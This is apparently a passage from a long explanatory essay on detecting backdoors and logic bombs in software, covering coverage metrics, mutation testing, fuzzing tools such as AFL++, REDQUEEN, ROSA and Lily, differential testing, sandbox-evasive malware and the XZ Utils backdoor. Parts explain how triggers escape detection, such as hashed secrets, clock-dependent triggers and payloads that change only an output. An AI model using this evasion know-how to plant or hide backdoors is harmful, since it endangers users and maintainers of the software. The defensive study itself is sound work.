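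| Branch | Every decision comes out both true and false | 6 | 5 |
| Condition | Every single comparison comes out both true and false | 6 | 5 |
| Path | Every possible route from start to finish runs | 6 | 3 |

Branch and condition coverage are the same here because each decision contains only one comparison. Suppose the third decision instead required both the secret reference number and an amount above 100,000 cents, and the program always evaluated both comparisons. One test could use the secret number with a small amount, and another could use a different number with a large amount. Each comparison would be true once and false once, which completes condition coverage, but the decision would be false both times and the payload would not run.

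Three decisions could give eight paths, but a fee cannot be both below the minimum and above the maximum, which leaves six. Thirty independent decisions in a row produce more than a billion paths, and a loop can produce an unlimited number, so testers rarely achieve full path coverage.

### Unexecuted code as a lead

The ten tests executed every statement except the payload, which is just below the trigger. In this program, a list of unexecuted lines is more useful than another million random tests.

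The percentage alone is less useful, because a one-statement payload in a program of 10,000 statements can remain unexecuted while coverage is 99.99 per cent. Test runs of real programs also leave many harmless lines unexecuted, such as those that handle a full disk, so a reviewer needs a way to decide which unexecuted lines to read first.

McDonell, Thober and colleagues (2019), in *CherryPie*, ranked code by how rarely it should run, reasoning that anyone who writes a damaging logic bomb must make it hard to trigger by accident. Their tool traces which parts of a program depend on several different pieces of its state, then uses symbolic execution to estimate the fraction of all possible states that would lead to each part. In the fee calculator, 2,500 of the 4.3 billion possible amounts lead to the minimum fee and one of the 4.3 billion possible reference numbers leads to the payload,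 so the payload is 2,500 times rarer.

In an early trial on the text adventure game Angband with a logic bomb inserted, CherryPie ruled out almost two thirds of the program's blocks. It rated the block containing the trigger a thousand times more likely to be a logic bomb than other blocks. The trial covered one bomb in one program, so it gives little idea of how many harmless blocks the tool would rank highly in other programs. The reasoning also fails for payloads that run often, as Volkswagen's did.

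### A failure with no branch of its own

Coverage identifies the trigger in the fee calculator because the payload is on its own line. If the author had built the comparison into the arithmetic that every call performs, the ten tests would have reached full statement and branch coverage while still getting only correct answers.

The same thing can happen by accident. In 2015 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a fault in the 787's generator control units that would appear after 248 days of continuous power. According to the FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2015), a counter in each unit's software would overflow, passing the largest value it could hold, and the unit would go into failsafe mode. If the four main units had started together, they would all go into failsafe mode at the same moment, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever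 the phase of flight. Having four units would not prevent this, because they ran the same software and would have been counting for the same time.

The directive does not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit counter that advances a hundred times a second overflows after 248.55 days. An instruction that adds one to such a counter runs within a hundredth of a second of start-up, and from then on a coverage tool marks it as executed. The 248-day limit doesn't have to appear anywhere in the code, because it comes from the counter's size. Failsafe mode presumably has its own code, but a tester can reach that code by simulating some other fault.

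Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, so a test can reveal a fault like this if it runs long enough or starts the counter near its limit. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install corrected software.

### Coverage and the number of faults found

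A test suite with higher coverage usually finds more faults, but it usually also contains more tests. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness when they ignored the number of tests, but typically a low to moderate one among suites of the same size. Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that reviews research on programming, concludes that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

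Studies of released software also give little support for using coverage as a measure of safety. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. Heavily used projects may have both better tests and more people reporting bugs, which weakens this comparison. The same review describes a study by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was high.

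Coverage is even less informative when nearly every suite scores close to the maximum. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that line coverage in AI-written suites was close to 100 per cent. Line coverage had a correlation of only 0.11 with mutation score, a measure of how many artificial faults a suite detects.

For hidden triggers, it matters whether the fault was already in the code when someone wrote the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied 101,123 tests that eleven AI models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, some kinds of coverage helped show which models' tests would catch the bug if it returned, but coverage was not a reliable guide to whether tests written from the faulty code exposed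 the bug.

For example, an AI system that reads the fee calculator's sabotaged code and aims for full coverage will write a test with reference number 2718281828. If it takes the expected fee from the code, that fee will be zero. Coverage is then 100 per cent, every test passes, and the suite contains a test that would fail if anyone removed the bomb.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between running faulty code and noticing the fault in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They collected 73,785 faulty AI-written programs, discarded those that almost any test would expose, and kept the hardest fault to find for each task, which left 6,066. AI-written test suites chosen for maximum statement coverage triggered wrong behaviour for 32.9 per cent of these faults, and suites chosen for branch coverage for 38.9 per cent. But the tests reported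 only 1 to 2 per cent of the faults, because their expected answers were often wrong or too weak. These rates apply to faults selected for being hard to find, and most of the original faults were easy to find.

### What mutation testing adds

Coverage records only that code ran. If someone deleted the expected fees from the ten tests and kept the calls to the function, coverage would stay the same even though the tests no longer checked anything. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults in the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small artificial fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, on which at least one test gives a different result. The score excludes mutants that behave exactly like the original.

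Here are five mutants of the sabotaged calculator:

| Change to the code | Result of the ten tests |
|---|---|
| Charge 3 per cent instead of 2 | Several fail |
| Apply the maximum only above 5,001 cents instead of 5,000 | The transfer of 250,050 cents fails |
| Apply the minimum to fees of 50 cents or less, instead of below 50 | All pass, because the program behaves exactly as before |
| Change the secret number to 2718281829 | All pass |
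| Make the payload charge 1 cent instead of 0 | All pass |

The last two mutants behave differently from the original, but the tests miss both, which should lead a reviewer to the trigger. In this version, coverage would lead there too. If the author had built the comparison into the arithmetic, coverage would show nothing unusual, but the mutant with the altered secret number would still pass every test, which would give a reviewer reason to ask what the number is for.

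It is less certain whether test suites with higher mutation scores detect more real faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls mutation analysis a stronger criterion than coverage and cites evidence that suites which detect more mutants also detect more real faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of human-written tests by Papadakis and colleagues, in which that relationship largely disappeared among suites of equal size. In Hamidi and colleagues' experiment, suites chosen for their mutation score triggered 32.2 per cent of the hard faults, slightly fewer than suites chosen for statement coverage. The researchers suggest that AI systems make different mistakes from the human ones that standard mutants imitate.

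Mutation testing also takes a lot of time. Running a five-minute test suite on 10,000 mutants would take one computer about 35 days. Someone must then examine the mutants that pass every test, and by Rice's theorem no tool can always tell which of them behave exactly like the original. In a large program, the mutant that points to a trigger may be among thousands of others that the tests missed for ordinary reasons.

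## Fuzzing, and how a triggered backdoor is noticed

Mutation testing measures the tests someone has already written, while a fuzzer generates new ones, often thousands a second. It may therefore try the fee calculator's secret reference number even though no tester would think of it. But triggering the payload doesn't reveal the backdoor unless something also detects that the payload ran. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would record the free transfer as a successful run.

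### The coverage-guided loop

AFL and its successor AFL++ begin with a few example inputs, called seeds, and repeat these steps:

1. Take an input from a queue, which at first holds only the seeds.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping bits, adding a small number or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the mutated input and record which edges the run takes. An edge is a jump from one block of code to another.
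4. Add the mutated input to the queue if it took a new edge, and otherwise discard it.

Recording edges gives more detail than listing the blocks that ran. For example, a run through blocks A, B, C, D and E executes the same blocks as a run through A, B, D, C and E, but takes different edges. The fuzzer also keeps a rough count of how often a run takes each edge.

Saving inputs lets the fuzzer build a complicated input in small steps. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* reports an experiment on GNU patch, a program that applies changes to a text file. Starting from a dummy text file, blind mutation reached 228 blocks of code. With a similar number of runs, a fuzzer that saved inputs that reached new edges got to 1,452 blocks, and AFL's full method, which also uses the counts, got to 1,765. The document is marked as out of date, and these figures come from a single program.

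### Guessing a number one byte at a time

The loop works well when a nearly correct input takes a new edge, which doesn't happen with the fee calculator's trigger. A computer stores the reference number as four bytes, each from 0 to 255, and the bytes of 2718281828 are 162, 5, 176 and 100. A number with three of these bytes right takes the same edges as a number with none right, so the fuzzer discards it and has to guess all four at once. That takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 50 days at a thousand runs a second.

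The remedy is to split the comparison before fuzzing, as lukas proposed in *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass* (2016), a post to AFL's users. A tool automatically replaces the single check with four nested ones:

```
if reference >> 24 == 162:
    if (reference >> 16) & 255 == 5:
        if (reference >> 8) & 255 == 176:
            if reference & 255 == 100:
                fee = 0
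```

The program behaves as before, but it now takes a new edge when the first byte of the reference number is 162. The fuzzer saves that input, and a later mutation can get the second byte right while keeping the first. Trying every value of each byte in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, instead of 2³².

A real fuzzer needs more tries because it has no information about which byte to change. Suppose that on each try it takes its best input so far, randomly picks one of the eight bytes that hold the amount and the reference number, and sets that byte to a random value. Each step then takes 2,048 tries on average, and all four steps take about 8,200 tries, or roughly eight seconds.

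Splitting also removes most of the benefit of a longer secret. Each extra byte adds at most 256 guesses, so a 64-bit reference number would take at most 2,048 guesses.

*Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU* (Fioraldi, 2019) describes a version for programs whose source code is unavailable. It records how many bytes of a comparison matched. Fioraldi warns that on some programs it makes no difference or slows the fuzzer down.

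Another method reads the secret from the comparison itself. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) presents a fuzzer that records both values whenever a program compares two. If the calculator runs with reference number 123456789, the record shows 123456789 beside 2718281828. The fuzzer finds the first value in its input, replaces it with the second and runs the program again. It also tries the numbers just above and below, in case the comparison was "less than" or "greater than". On a benchmark of planted bugs, REDQUEEN found all but two of the 2,265 listed.

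REDQUEEN depends on the input reaching the comparison almost unchanged. It can undo simple conversions, such as a reversed byte order or a number written as decimal digits. If the program checks a checksum (a value calculated from the rest of the file), REDQUEEN temporarily disables the check and repairs the input afterwards.

### Triggers that give no partial feedback

Neither method helps when the program scrambles the input irreversibly before checking it. Suppose the calculator compared a cryptographic hash of the reference number with a stored hash. Splitting that comparison would reveal when the first byte of the hash matched, but any change to the reference number produces a completely different hash, so an input with one matching byte is no better a starting point than any other. Matching the first two bytes takes about 65,000 tries, the first three about 17 million, and so on. REDQUEEN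 could read the stored hash but could not work back to a number that produces it.

The mathmain package, which derives a decryption key from a matrix, is safe from fuzzers for this reason. So is the XZ Utils backdoor, which runs only for someone who can produce a valid digital signature. But many projects publish coverage reports, and code that no fuzzer can reach may attract attention. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest this may be why the XZ attackers disabled the project's fuzzing.

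A fuzzer normally changes only a program's input, so it can't set off a trigger that depends on the date. The library's late-fee function compares today's date directly with 17 May 2029, but it gets today's date from the clock. Once a tester supplies the date as an input, a fuzzer that copies values out of comparisons could find that date in a few runs. Changing the input also can't set off triggers that depend on properties of the machine, such as whether Davis Lu's account was disabled.

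*Finding Bug-Inducing Program Environments* (2023) extends fuzzing to the environment a program reads. Its prototype changes files as well as inputs and found 13 bugs in seven widely used network protocol implementations. A tester still has to put each part of the environment under the fuzzer's control, and the prototype covers only files.

A trigger that needs many repetitions or a long wait is hard to reach because fuzzers get their speed from short, independent runs. AFL normally starts each run from a fresh copy of the program, so a counter in memory resets each time. By default it also stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual, so the half-hour delay in Sharp7Extend would never finish. Even within one run, AFL treats all counts of 128 or more for a branch as the same. If code misbehaves on its ten-thousandth repetition, AFL therefore can't detect progress between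 the 128th and the 9,999th.

Fuzzing often misses the relevant code because nobody connected the fuzzer to it. Fuzzing a library requires a harness, a short program that passes the generated inputs to some of the library's functions. Kokkonis and colleagues examined 337 code changes in 12 open-source projects and found that fuzzing covered only about 32 per cent of the changed lines on average, mainly because the harnesses were limited. *InsightQL* (2025) reports that most of the main obstacles to fuzzing in three libraries did not depend on the input, so extra fuzzing time would often have been wasted.

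AI can help with some of these obstacles. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a system that treats a fuzzer as stuck after two minutes without a new saved input. The system then uses a language model to generate new mutations from the execution trace and variable values. A model that reads the code may identify which file format or constant a condition requires, but it cannot reverse a good cryptographic hash.

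### Why a crash is not enough

Even when a fuzzer reaches a trigger, it usually has only a very crude oracle for recognizing wrong behavior. According to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), fuzzing in practice still relies largely on crashes alone. Hardly any program should crash, so this oracle can be used without knowing what a program is for. It has also been very productive. Google's free fuzzing service had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023.

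A well-made backdoor does not crash the program when triggered. When a fuzzer sends ":)" as the username to the altered vsFTPd, the server opens a root shell and keeps running. The fuzzer saves the input because it reached new control-flow edges, but does not report a problem.

A tester can detect wrong behaviour without knowing the right answer by comparing related runs. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the results of two such runs should compare. In the fee calculator, a transfer of 100 dollars should cost the same whatever its reference number, so a tester can run the same transfer with two different reference numbers and check that the fees match. A metamorphic oracle is an oracle based on such a rule. Fuzzers with metamorphic oracles have found logic errors in compilers and database systems.

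Donaldson (2026) argues in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the oracle problem links fuzzing with formal methods. The fee example shows this link, because the rule that a reference number must not affect the fee is part of the specification that a full proof would cover.

### How ROSA compares similar runs

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a metamorphic oracle for backdoors that needs no rule written for each program. The oracle checks whether inputs that a program handles in nearly the same way have the same kinds of effect outside the program. ROSA measures those effects by the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

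Their main example is sudo, a Unix command that runs another command with a different user's privileges if the person types the right password. In the sabotaged version, the password "let_me_in" works for everyone. The tester never gives the fuzzer a real password, so every run should end with an error message. ROSA then works as follows:

1. AFL++ runs for about a minute and tries passwords such as "test" and "testtttttttt". ROSA stores each one that takes a new combination of edges, together with the types of system call it caused. These are the representative inputs.
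2. AFL++ runs again for several hours. For each new password, ROSA finds the representative input whose edges are most similar.
3. ROSA compares the types of system call in the two runs. If one run used a type that the other did not, it reports the new password as suspicious.
4. A person examines the report.

ROSA measures similarity by the Hamming distance, which is the number of edges that only one of the two runs took. Suppose a new input takes edges 1, 2, 3 and 4. A stored input that takes edges 1 and 3 is at distance 2, and one that takes only edge 2 is at distance 3, so ROSA chooses the first. It then calculates the same distance for the types of system call and makes a report if the result is above zero.

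*ROSA* (2025), a summary by the researchers' group, BINSEC, follows two passwords through these steps. A string of t's with a line break in the middle is closest to "test" and causes the same types of call, so ROSA classes it as safe. "let_me_in" is closest to "testtttttttt", but it makes the program start a new process and run the requested command. The person examining the report sees that a command ran without a valid password.

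If the first phase is too short, ROSA has too few representative inputs and reports ordinary behaviour as suspicious. A longer phase reduces this problem, but if it is too long, AFL++ may trigger the backdoor before it ends, and ROSA would store the result as an example of normal behaviour.

### Results on seventeen backdoors

To test ROSA, Kokkonis and colleagues built a benchmark called ROSARUM, which contains seven authentic backdoors and ten synthetic ones. Four of the authentic backdoors come from router firmware and three from the attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. One synthetic backdoor is the sudo example, and a researcher outside the ROSA project planted the other nine in widely used open-source programs. ROSA's developers ran the tool on those nine without knowing how they worked.

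They ran ten eight-hour campaigns for each backdoor, and ten more for the Belkin router with different seeds. ROSA found each of the 17 backdoors at least once and succeeded in 156 of the 180 campaigns. The average time to the first triggering input was about an hour and a half, excluding the Belkin campaigns with standard seeds. The table compares some of these results with those of Stringer, a 2017 tool that examines a program without running it and lists fixed strings that might be part of a trigger.

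| Program | Successful ROSA campaigns (of 10) | Average time | Average inputs to check by hand | Strings listed by Stringer | Did Stringer find it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Linksys router | 10 | 1 min | 1 | 0 | No |
| vsFTPd | 10 | 6 min | 4 | 117 | No |
| sudo | 10 | 8 min | 1 | 137 | No |
| SQLite | 10 | 1 h 3 min | 26 | 226 | No |
| ProFTPD | 6 | 3 h 38 min | 8 | 314 | Yes |
| libsndfile | 7 | 5 h 5 min | 12 | 8 | Yes |
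| Belkin router, standard seeds | 0 | none found | 4 | 0 | No |
| Belkin router, URL seeds | 7 | 3 h 49 min | 5 | 0 | No |

In the 24 failed campaigns, AFL++ never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did, ROSA's oracle detected the change in behaviour. These 17 backdoors were therefore harder to trigger than to detect once triggered.

Whether AFL++ found the Belkin backdoor depended on the seeds. The backdoor responds to a secret value in a web address, and AFL++ never found it from its standard seeds for web servers. It found the backdoor in seven out of ten campaigns after the researchers supplied very simple requests containing only an address. Someone checking an unfamiliar router could sensibly try web addresses, but would not know in advance that the trigger was there.

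A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per campaign on average, at about two minutes each. Checking every input AFL++ had saved would have meant between 167 and about 12,000 per program. The ProFTPD report was easy to judge because the program had switched to the root user and started a shell. ROSA also raises false alarms. It reported between two and six inputs per campaign in the ten Belkin campaigns that never triggered the backdoor, so a clean program might produce a similar number.

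Stringer was almost 2,000 times faster but found only four of the 17 backdoors, and it listed an average of 308 strings per program. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because ROSA's developers designed the benchmark and Stringer looks only for triggers that contain fixed strings. The benchmark also left out all three cases where Stringer's paper reported hard-coded credentials. The firmware in two of them would not run on modern systems, and ROSA's developers concluded that the third was not a backdoor. Three other tools were no longer available or did not work.

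The results may also slightly overstate how well ROSA works. The researchers chose one minute for the first phase after trying lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes on the same benchmark. The choice was not critical there, since 72 per cent of campaigns succeeded even at the worst setting. But in their 2026 paper on Lily, a tool that compares versions of a program, Kokkonis and colleagues write that the length needs careful adjustment for each program and computer. They also left the XZ backdoor out of ROSA's benchmark because no fuzzer could trigger it in a reasonable time.

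### Payloads that change only an answer

ROSA's oracle relies on the payload changing the program's system calls. In the Lily paper, Kokkonis and colleagues justify this by arguing that every interaction with the outside world goes through system calls, so "any meaningful code-level backdoor must invoke them". That is reasonable for a backdoor that opens a shell or reads private files, but a payload can also do harm through a system call the program would have made anyway.

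Suppose the fee calculator is part of a program that reads a transfer from one file and writes the fee to another. For an ordinary transfer of 100 dollars, the program opens the files, reads the transfer and writes "200". For a transfer with the secret reference number, it opens the same files, reads the transfer and writes "0". ROSA compares only the types of call, so it finds zero distance between the two runs and classes the second as safe, even though AFL++ has reached the trigger and saved the input that exposes it.

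ROSA will never detect the calculator's payload, even though a fuzzer can trigger it within seconds. The payload in mathmain would stand out in a list of system calls because it starts a remote-access tool, but a fuzzer has practically no chance of triggering it.

Kokkonis and colleagues accept that an advanced backdoor might escape the oracle, but they expect this to take the attacker extra effort, which could make the code more noticeable. Some of the backdoors they tested used only types of system call that were common in ordinary runs, and ROSA still found them. The argument about extra effort applies to an attacker who wants access to the machine, but not to one who wants a free transfer, because changing a number doesn't change the system calls. In the conference slides *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2026) define the scope more narrowly, as any backdoor "materialized through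 system calls".

Finding a wrong answer requires an oracle that checks the answer. For the calculator, the rule that the reference number must not affect the fee is enough. A tester can write a harness that calculates each fee twice, once with the fuzzer's reference number and once with zero, and deliberately crashes if the fees differ. For a 100-dollar transfer with the secret number, the fees are 0 and 200 cents, so the harness crashes and an ordinary fuzzer reports it.

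This rule would miss a similar trigger on the amount. If every transfer of exactly 123,456 cents were free, both calculations would return zero and agree. A second rule, that a larger transfer never has a lower fee than a smaller one, would catch this, because the fee for 123,455 cents is 2,469 cents. Each rule catches only the mistakes that break it, and someone who understands fees has to think of each rule.

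For a small program, a simpler check is to go through the inputs in the fuzzer's queue by hand. With the comparison split into bytes, the calculator has so few edges that AFL++ would save at most about a dozen inputs. One of them would contain the secret reference number, and a tester who worked out the correct fee for each input would find the free transfer. If the fuzzer saved thousands of inputs, the tester would need an automatic way to get the correct answers.

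## Comparing two runs: differential testing

A second program can supply those answers. Suppose another programmer, who has never seen the payment company's code, writes a fee calculator from the same specification. For a 100-dollar transfer with reference number 2718281828, the new calculator returns 200 cents and the sabotaged one returns 0. A tester who sees both results knows at least one program is wrong, without working out the fee. Differential testing uses such disagreements as its oracle. A computer can compare millions of runs, and a person needs to look only at the few that differ.

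A comparison reveals a trigger only if at least one test satisfies it and the two runs do not then go wrong in the same way. A second program does not make the trigger easier to satisfy, so the tester still needs a fuzzer or some other way to reach it.

### Independently written programs

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers. They gave the same source code to several compilers and ran the resulting programs. If one program printed something different from the others, its compiler might have a bug. Compilers rejected random text almost at once, so the engineers generated seven grades of input, from strings of characters up to valid programs that printed the values of their variables.

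Two correct compilers can also produce different results, because the C standard leaves some behavior up to the compiler. When a test produced a difference, the engineers generated the test again with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the rules of the language.

McKeeman calls command-line options, configuration files and environment variables "forgotten inputs". When the engineers began to vary the options too, the first test showed that one compiler could not compile its own header files. They had moved part of the environment e into the declared input x, as a tester does when injecting the clock.

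Developers often answered these bug reports with "Nobody would do that". For an accidental bug, this can be a good reason to fix other bugs first, but a tester searching for triggers cannot dismiss a difference just because the input is strange.

The study that found no errors in the middle stages of the CompCert compiler used tests from a later generator, Csmith. By 2011 Csmith's developers had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. They had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test, which suggests that shared faults are rare. But an earlier experiment designed to measure shared faults found many more than chance would explain.

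### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Engineers had proposed N-version programming, which runs several independently written versions of a critical program at once and accepts the majority's answer. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by asking students at two American universities to write a program that examines radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

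The students worked separately and wrote 27 versions from the same specification. To be accepted, each version had to pass 200 random tests. Each version got a different set, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs.

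More than one version failed in 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 such tests. The last column of the table breaks that figure down.

| Versions that failed on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected if failures were independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | 0.001 |

Two versions from different universities failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected by chance. Another version failed on 71 inputs, and a version from the other university also failed on each of them. A tester comparing only that pair might have seen no disagreement on those inputs. The data do not show whether the two outputs matched, because a version counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, and two versions can be wrong in different ways.

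Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain either mistake.

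The experiment covered one small problem, and the researchers caution that other programs may behave differently. Comparison would also have caught most of the failures. Roughly 16,500 tests made at least one version fail, and in 92 per cent of them only one did, so its output would have differed from that of any other version. More than half of those single failures came from one unusually poor version.

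Knight and Leveson studied accidental errors rather than sabotage. A programmer who doesn't know the secret reference number has practically no chance of writing the same exception into a second fee calculator, so an independent version is better for detecting sabotage than for detecting a misunderstanding both programmers share. That advantage disappears if one person controls both versions or if both import the same sabotaged library.

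Cost used to limit the method, since writing N versions takes about N times as much work as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that AI has made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if a single AI model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect independent mistakes than with 27 separate students.

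### Successive versions of one program

Most programs have no second, independently written version to compare against, but nearly all have an earlier version. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how Google's engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. If the previous fee calculator had no bomb, running both versions on the secret reference number would expose the bomb in the new one. But new versions often change results on purpose, so somebody has to separate the intended differences from the others.

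Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily to do this sorting automatically for backdoors. ROSA, their earlier tool, compares runs of a single version. According to Marcozzi and Kokkonis, in *Bringing automatic detection of backdoors to the CI pipeline*, its false alarms and the amount of testing it can need make it unsuitable for checking every change to a project. Lily checks either a commit, which is one recorded change in a repository, or a whole release:

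1. Lily runs the new version on inputs that the fuzzer saved while checking earlier versions. For each input, it records which types of system call the program makes. These sets of calls define the new version's typical behaviour.
2. The fuzzer AFL++ tests the new version for ten minutes, starting from the same saved inputs.
3. Lily examines each further input that AFL++ saves. If the set of calls exactly matches one from step 1, Lily treats the input as safe.
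4. Otherwise, Lily runs the old version on that input. If the old version makes the same set of calls, the change did not cause the behaviour. If it does not, Lily reports a possible backdoor.
5. Lily then lists the changed lines that appear responsible.

With the altered vsFTPd, the username ":)" made the new release produce a combination of calls that had not appeared with any saved input or in the previous release. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily narrowed these to seven lines in one file.

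Lily reports only behaviour that is both absent from the old version and atypical of the new one. It therefore ignores a new log file that the program writes on every run, and a rarely used export function that the old version already had. To measure how much each requirement contributes, the researchers ran Lily twenty times on each of 432 genuine commits and 50 genuine release updates from 13 open-source programs, having checked by hand that none contained a backdoor.

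| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms in 8,640 commit runs | False alarms in 1,000 release runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour absent from the old version | 902 (10.4%) | 581 (58.1%) |
| Behaviour atypical of the new version | 1,168 (13.5%) | 199 (19.9%) |
| Both | 17 (0.2%) | 43 (4.3%) |

Forty of the 43 false alarms on releases came from two updates of the sound library libsndfile. Lily flagged both updates in every run, so repeating the check would not have removed these false alarms.

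The researchers then planted backdoors in 13 commits and 50 releases. Lily detected them in 233 of 260 commit runs (90 per cent) and 828 of 1,000 release runs (83 per cent), and it caught every backdoor at least once. It did worst on old releases whose fuzzing harnesses were still immature, such as those of libpng, where it detected the backdoor in 31 of 80 runs.

Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would have stopped the attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. A single ten-minute run would likely, but not certainly, have been enough. In the commit trials, Lily caught the vsFTPd backdoor in all 20 runs, the PHP one in 16 and the ProFTPD one in 14.

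If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, a false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would mean that only about 4 per cent of Lily's alarms were genuine. Maintainers could still check them, because the average report for each program contained at most a dozen lines, even when the releases differed by two million lines.

Lily cannot detect a backdoor that was in the program before monitoring began, because the old and new versions behave alike, so the researchers suggest auditing a project with ROSA first. Like ROSA, Lily observes only types of system call, so it would miss the fee calculator's free transfer. When the researchers simulated an attack on Lily's record of typical behaviour, detection fell to 54 per cent for commits and 46 per cent for releases. A hardened mode restored detection to 90 and 84 per cent, but raised false alarms to 2.5 per cent for commits and 18.2 per cent for releases.

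### One program in several environments

The road tests of Volkswagen's cars compared how the same software behaved in two environments. Malware researchers make a similar comparison by running one sample on several analysis systems. If the sample writes files and contacts a server on one system but does nothing on another, it may have detected that the second was a test environment.

Such a comparison needs a baseline, because a program's behavior also varies from run to run. In *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes. About a quarter of the samples made different lasting changes from one run to another in the same sandbox.

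Their tool, Disarm, measures the distance between two runs as the share of all recorded actions that occurred in only one of them. Its score is the largest distance between runs in different sandboxes minus the largest distance between runs in the same sandbox. For example, if runs in different sandboxes differ by up to 0.9 and runs in the same sandbox by up to 0.2, the score is 0.7. Disarm flags samples that score above 0.4. Of 185 samples that the researchers had classified by hand, it flagged all 43 that behaved differently between sandboxes and one that did not.

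In a larger collection of 1,686 samples, Disarm flagged 431, or 26 per cent. Treating every lasting difference as suspicious would have flagged 990. A high score does not prove that a sample was avoiding analysis. Some samples needed software, such as Java, that some sandboxes lacked, and four in the hand-classified set failed on a German copy of Windows.

Disarm's four sandboxes all ran inside an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's hardware, so malware that recognised the emulator could behave the same way in all of them. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) therefore added a physical computer with no monitoring software on it, compared the computer's disk before and after each run, and recorded its network traffic from outside. *BareCloud* also ran each sample on three systems that used different kinds of emulation or virtualisation.

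The researchers chose a cautious threshold. Among 230 samples they had classified by hand, every sample above the threshold was evasive, but only 40 per cent of the evasive samples were above it. With this threshold, BareCloud flagged 5,835 of 110,005 recent samples. Nobody had classified this larger collection, so the false positive rate on it is unknown.

Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made no lasting changes on any of the three simulated systems but made some on the physical computer. Comparing only the simulated systems would have made those samples look consistently inactive. The comparison still shows nothing if a sample stays inactive on the physical computer too.

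### The XZ Utils backdoor

A developer discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools widely used in Linux distributions, after noticing that logging in had become slower. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan spent three years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, gained access to the repository and added the backdoor piece by piece. The backdoor was active in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from early 2024.

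The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH does not itself use XZ's compression library, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified their SSH servers in a way that loaded it indirectly. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys. The holder of one particular key could then run any command on the machine.

The attacker put most of the malicious code in the public Git repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions that extracted it during a build were only in the release tarballs, the source code archives a project publishes with each version. *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), a statement by the project's original maintainer, notes that the repository files are harmless without those instructions. Anyone who built XZ from the repository got a clean library, while distributions that built it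 from the tarball could get the backdoor.

Comparing the tarball with the repository would have shown the extra instructions, but among many harmless differences. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* explains that projects may leave test data out of a tarball or add documentation and version numbers. XZ's tarballs also contain a lot of automatically generated configuration code. According to *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), poor auditing of these differences helped make the attack possible, and checking them across a whole distribution is hard and boring.

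Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, was using Debian's development version when he noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that an attempted login by a nonexistent user took 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The server refused the login both times, so a test that checked only the server's response would have passed.

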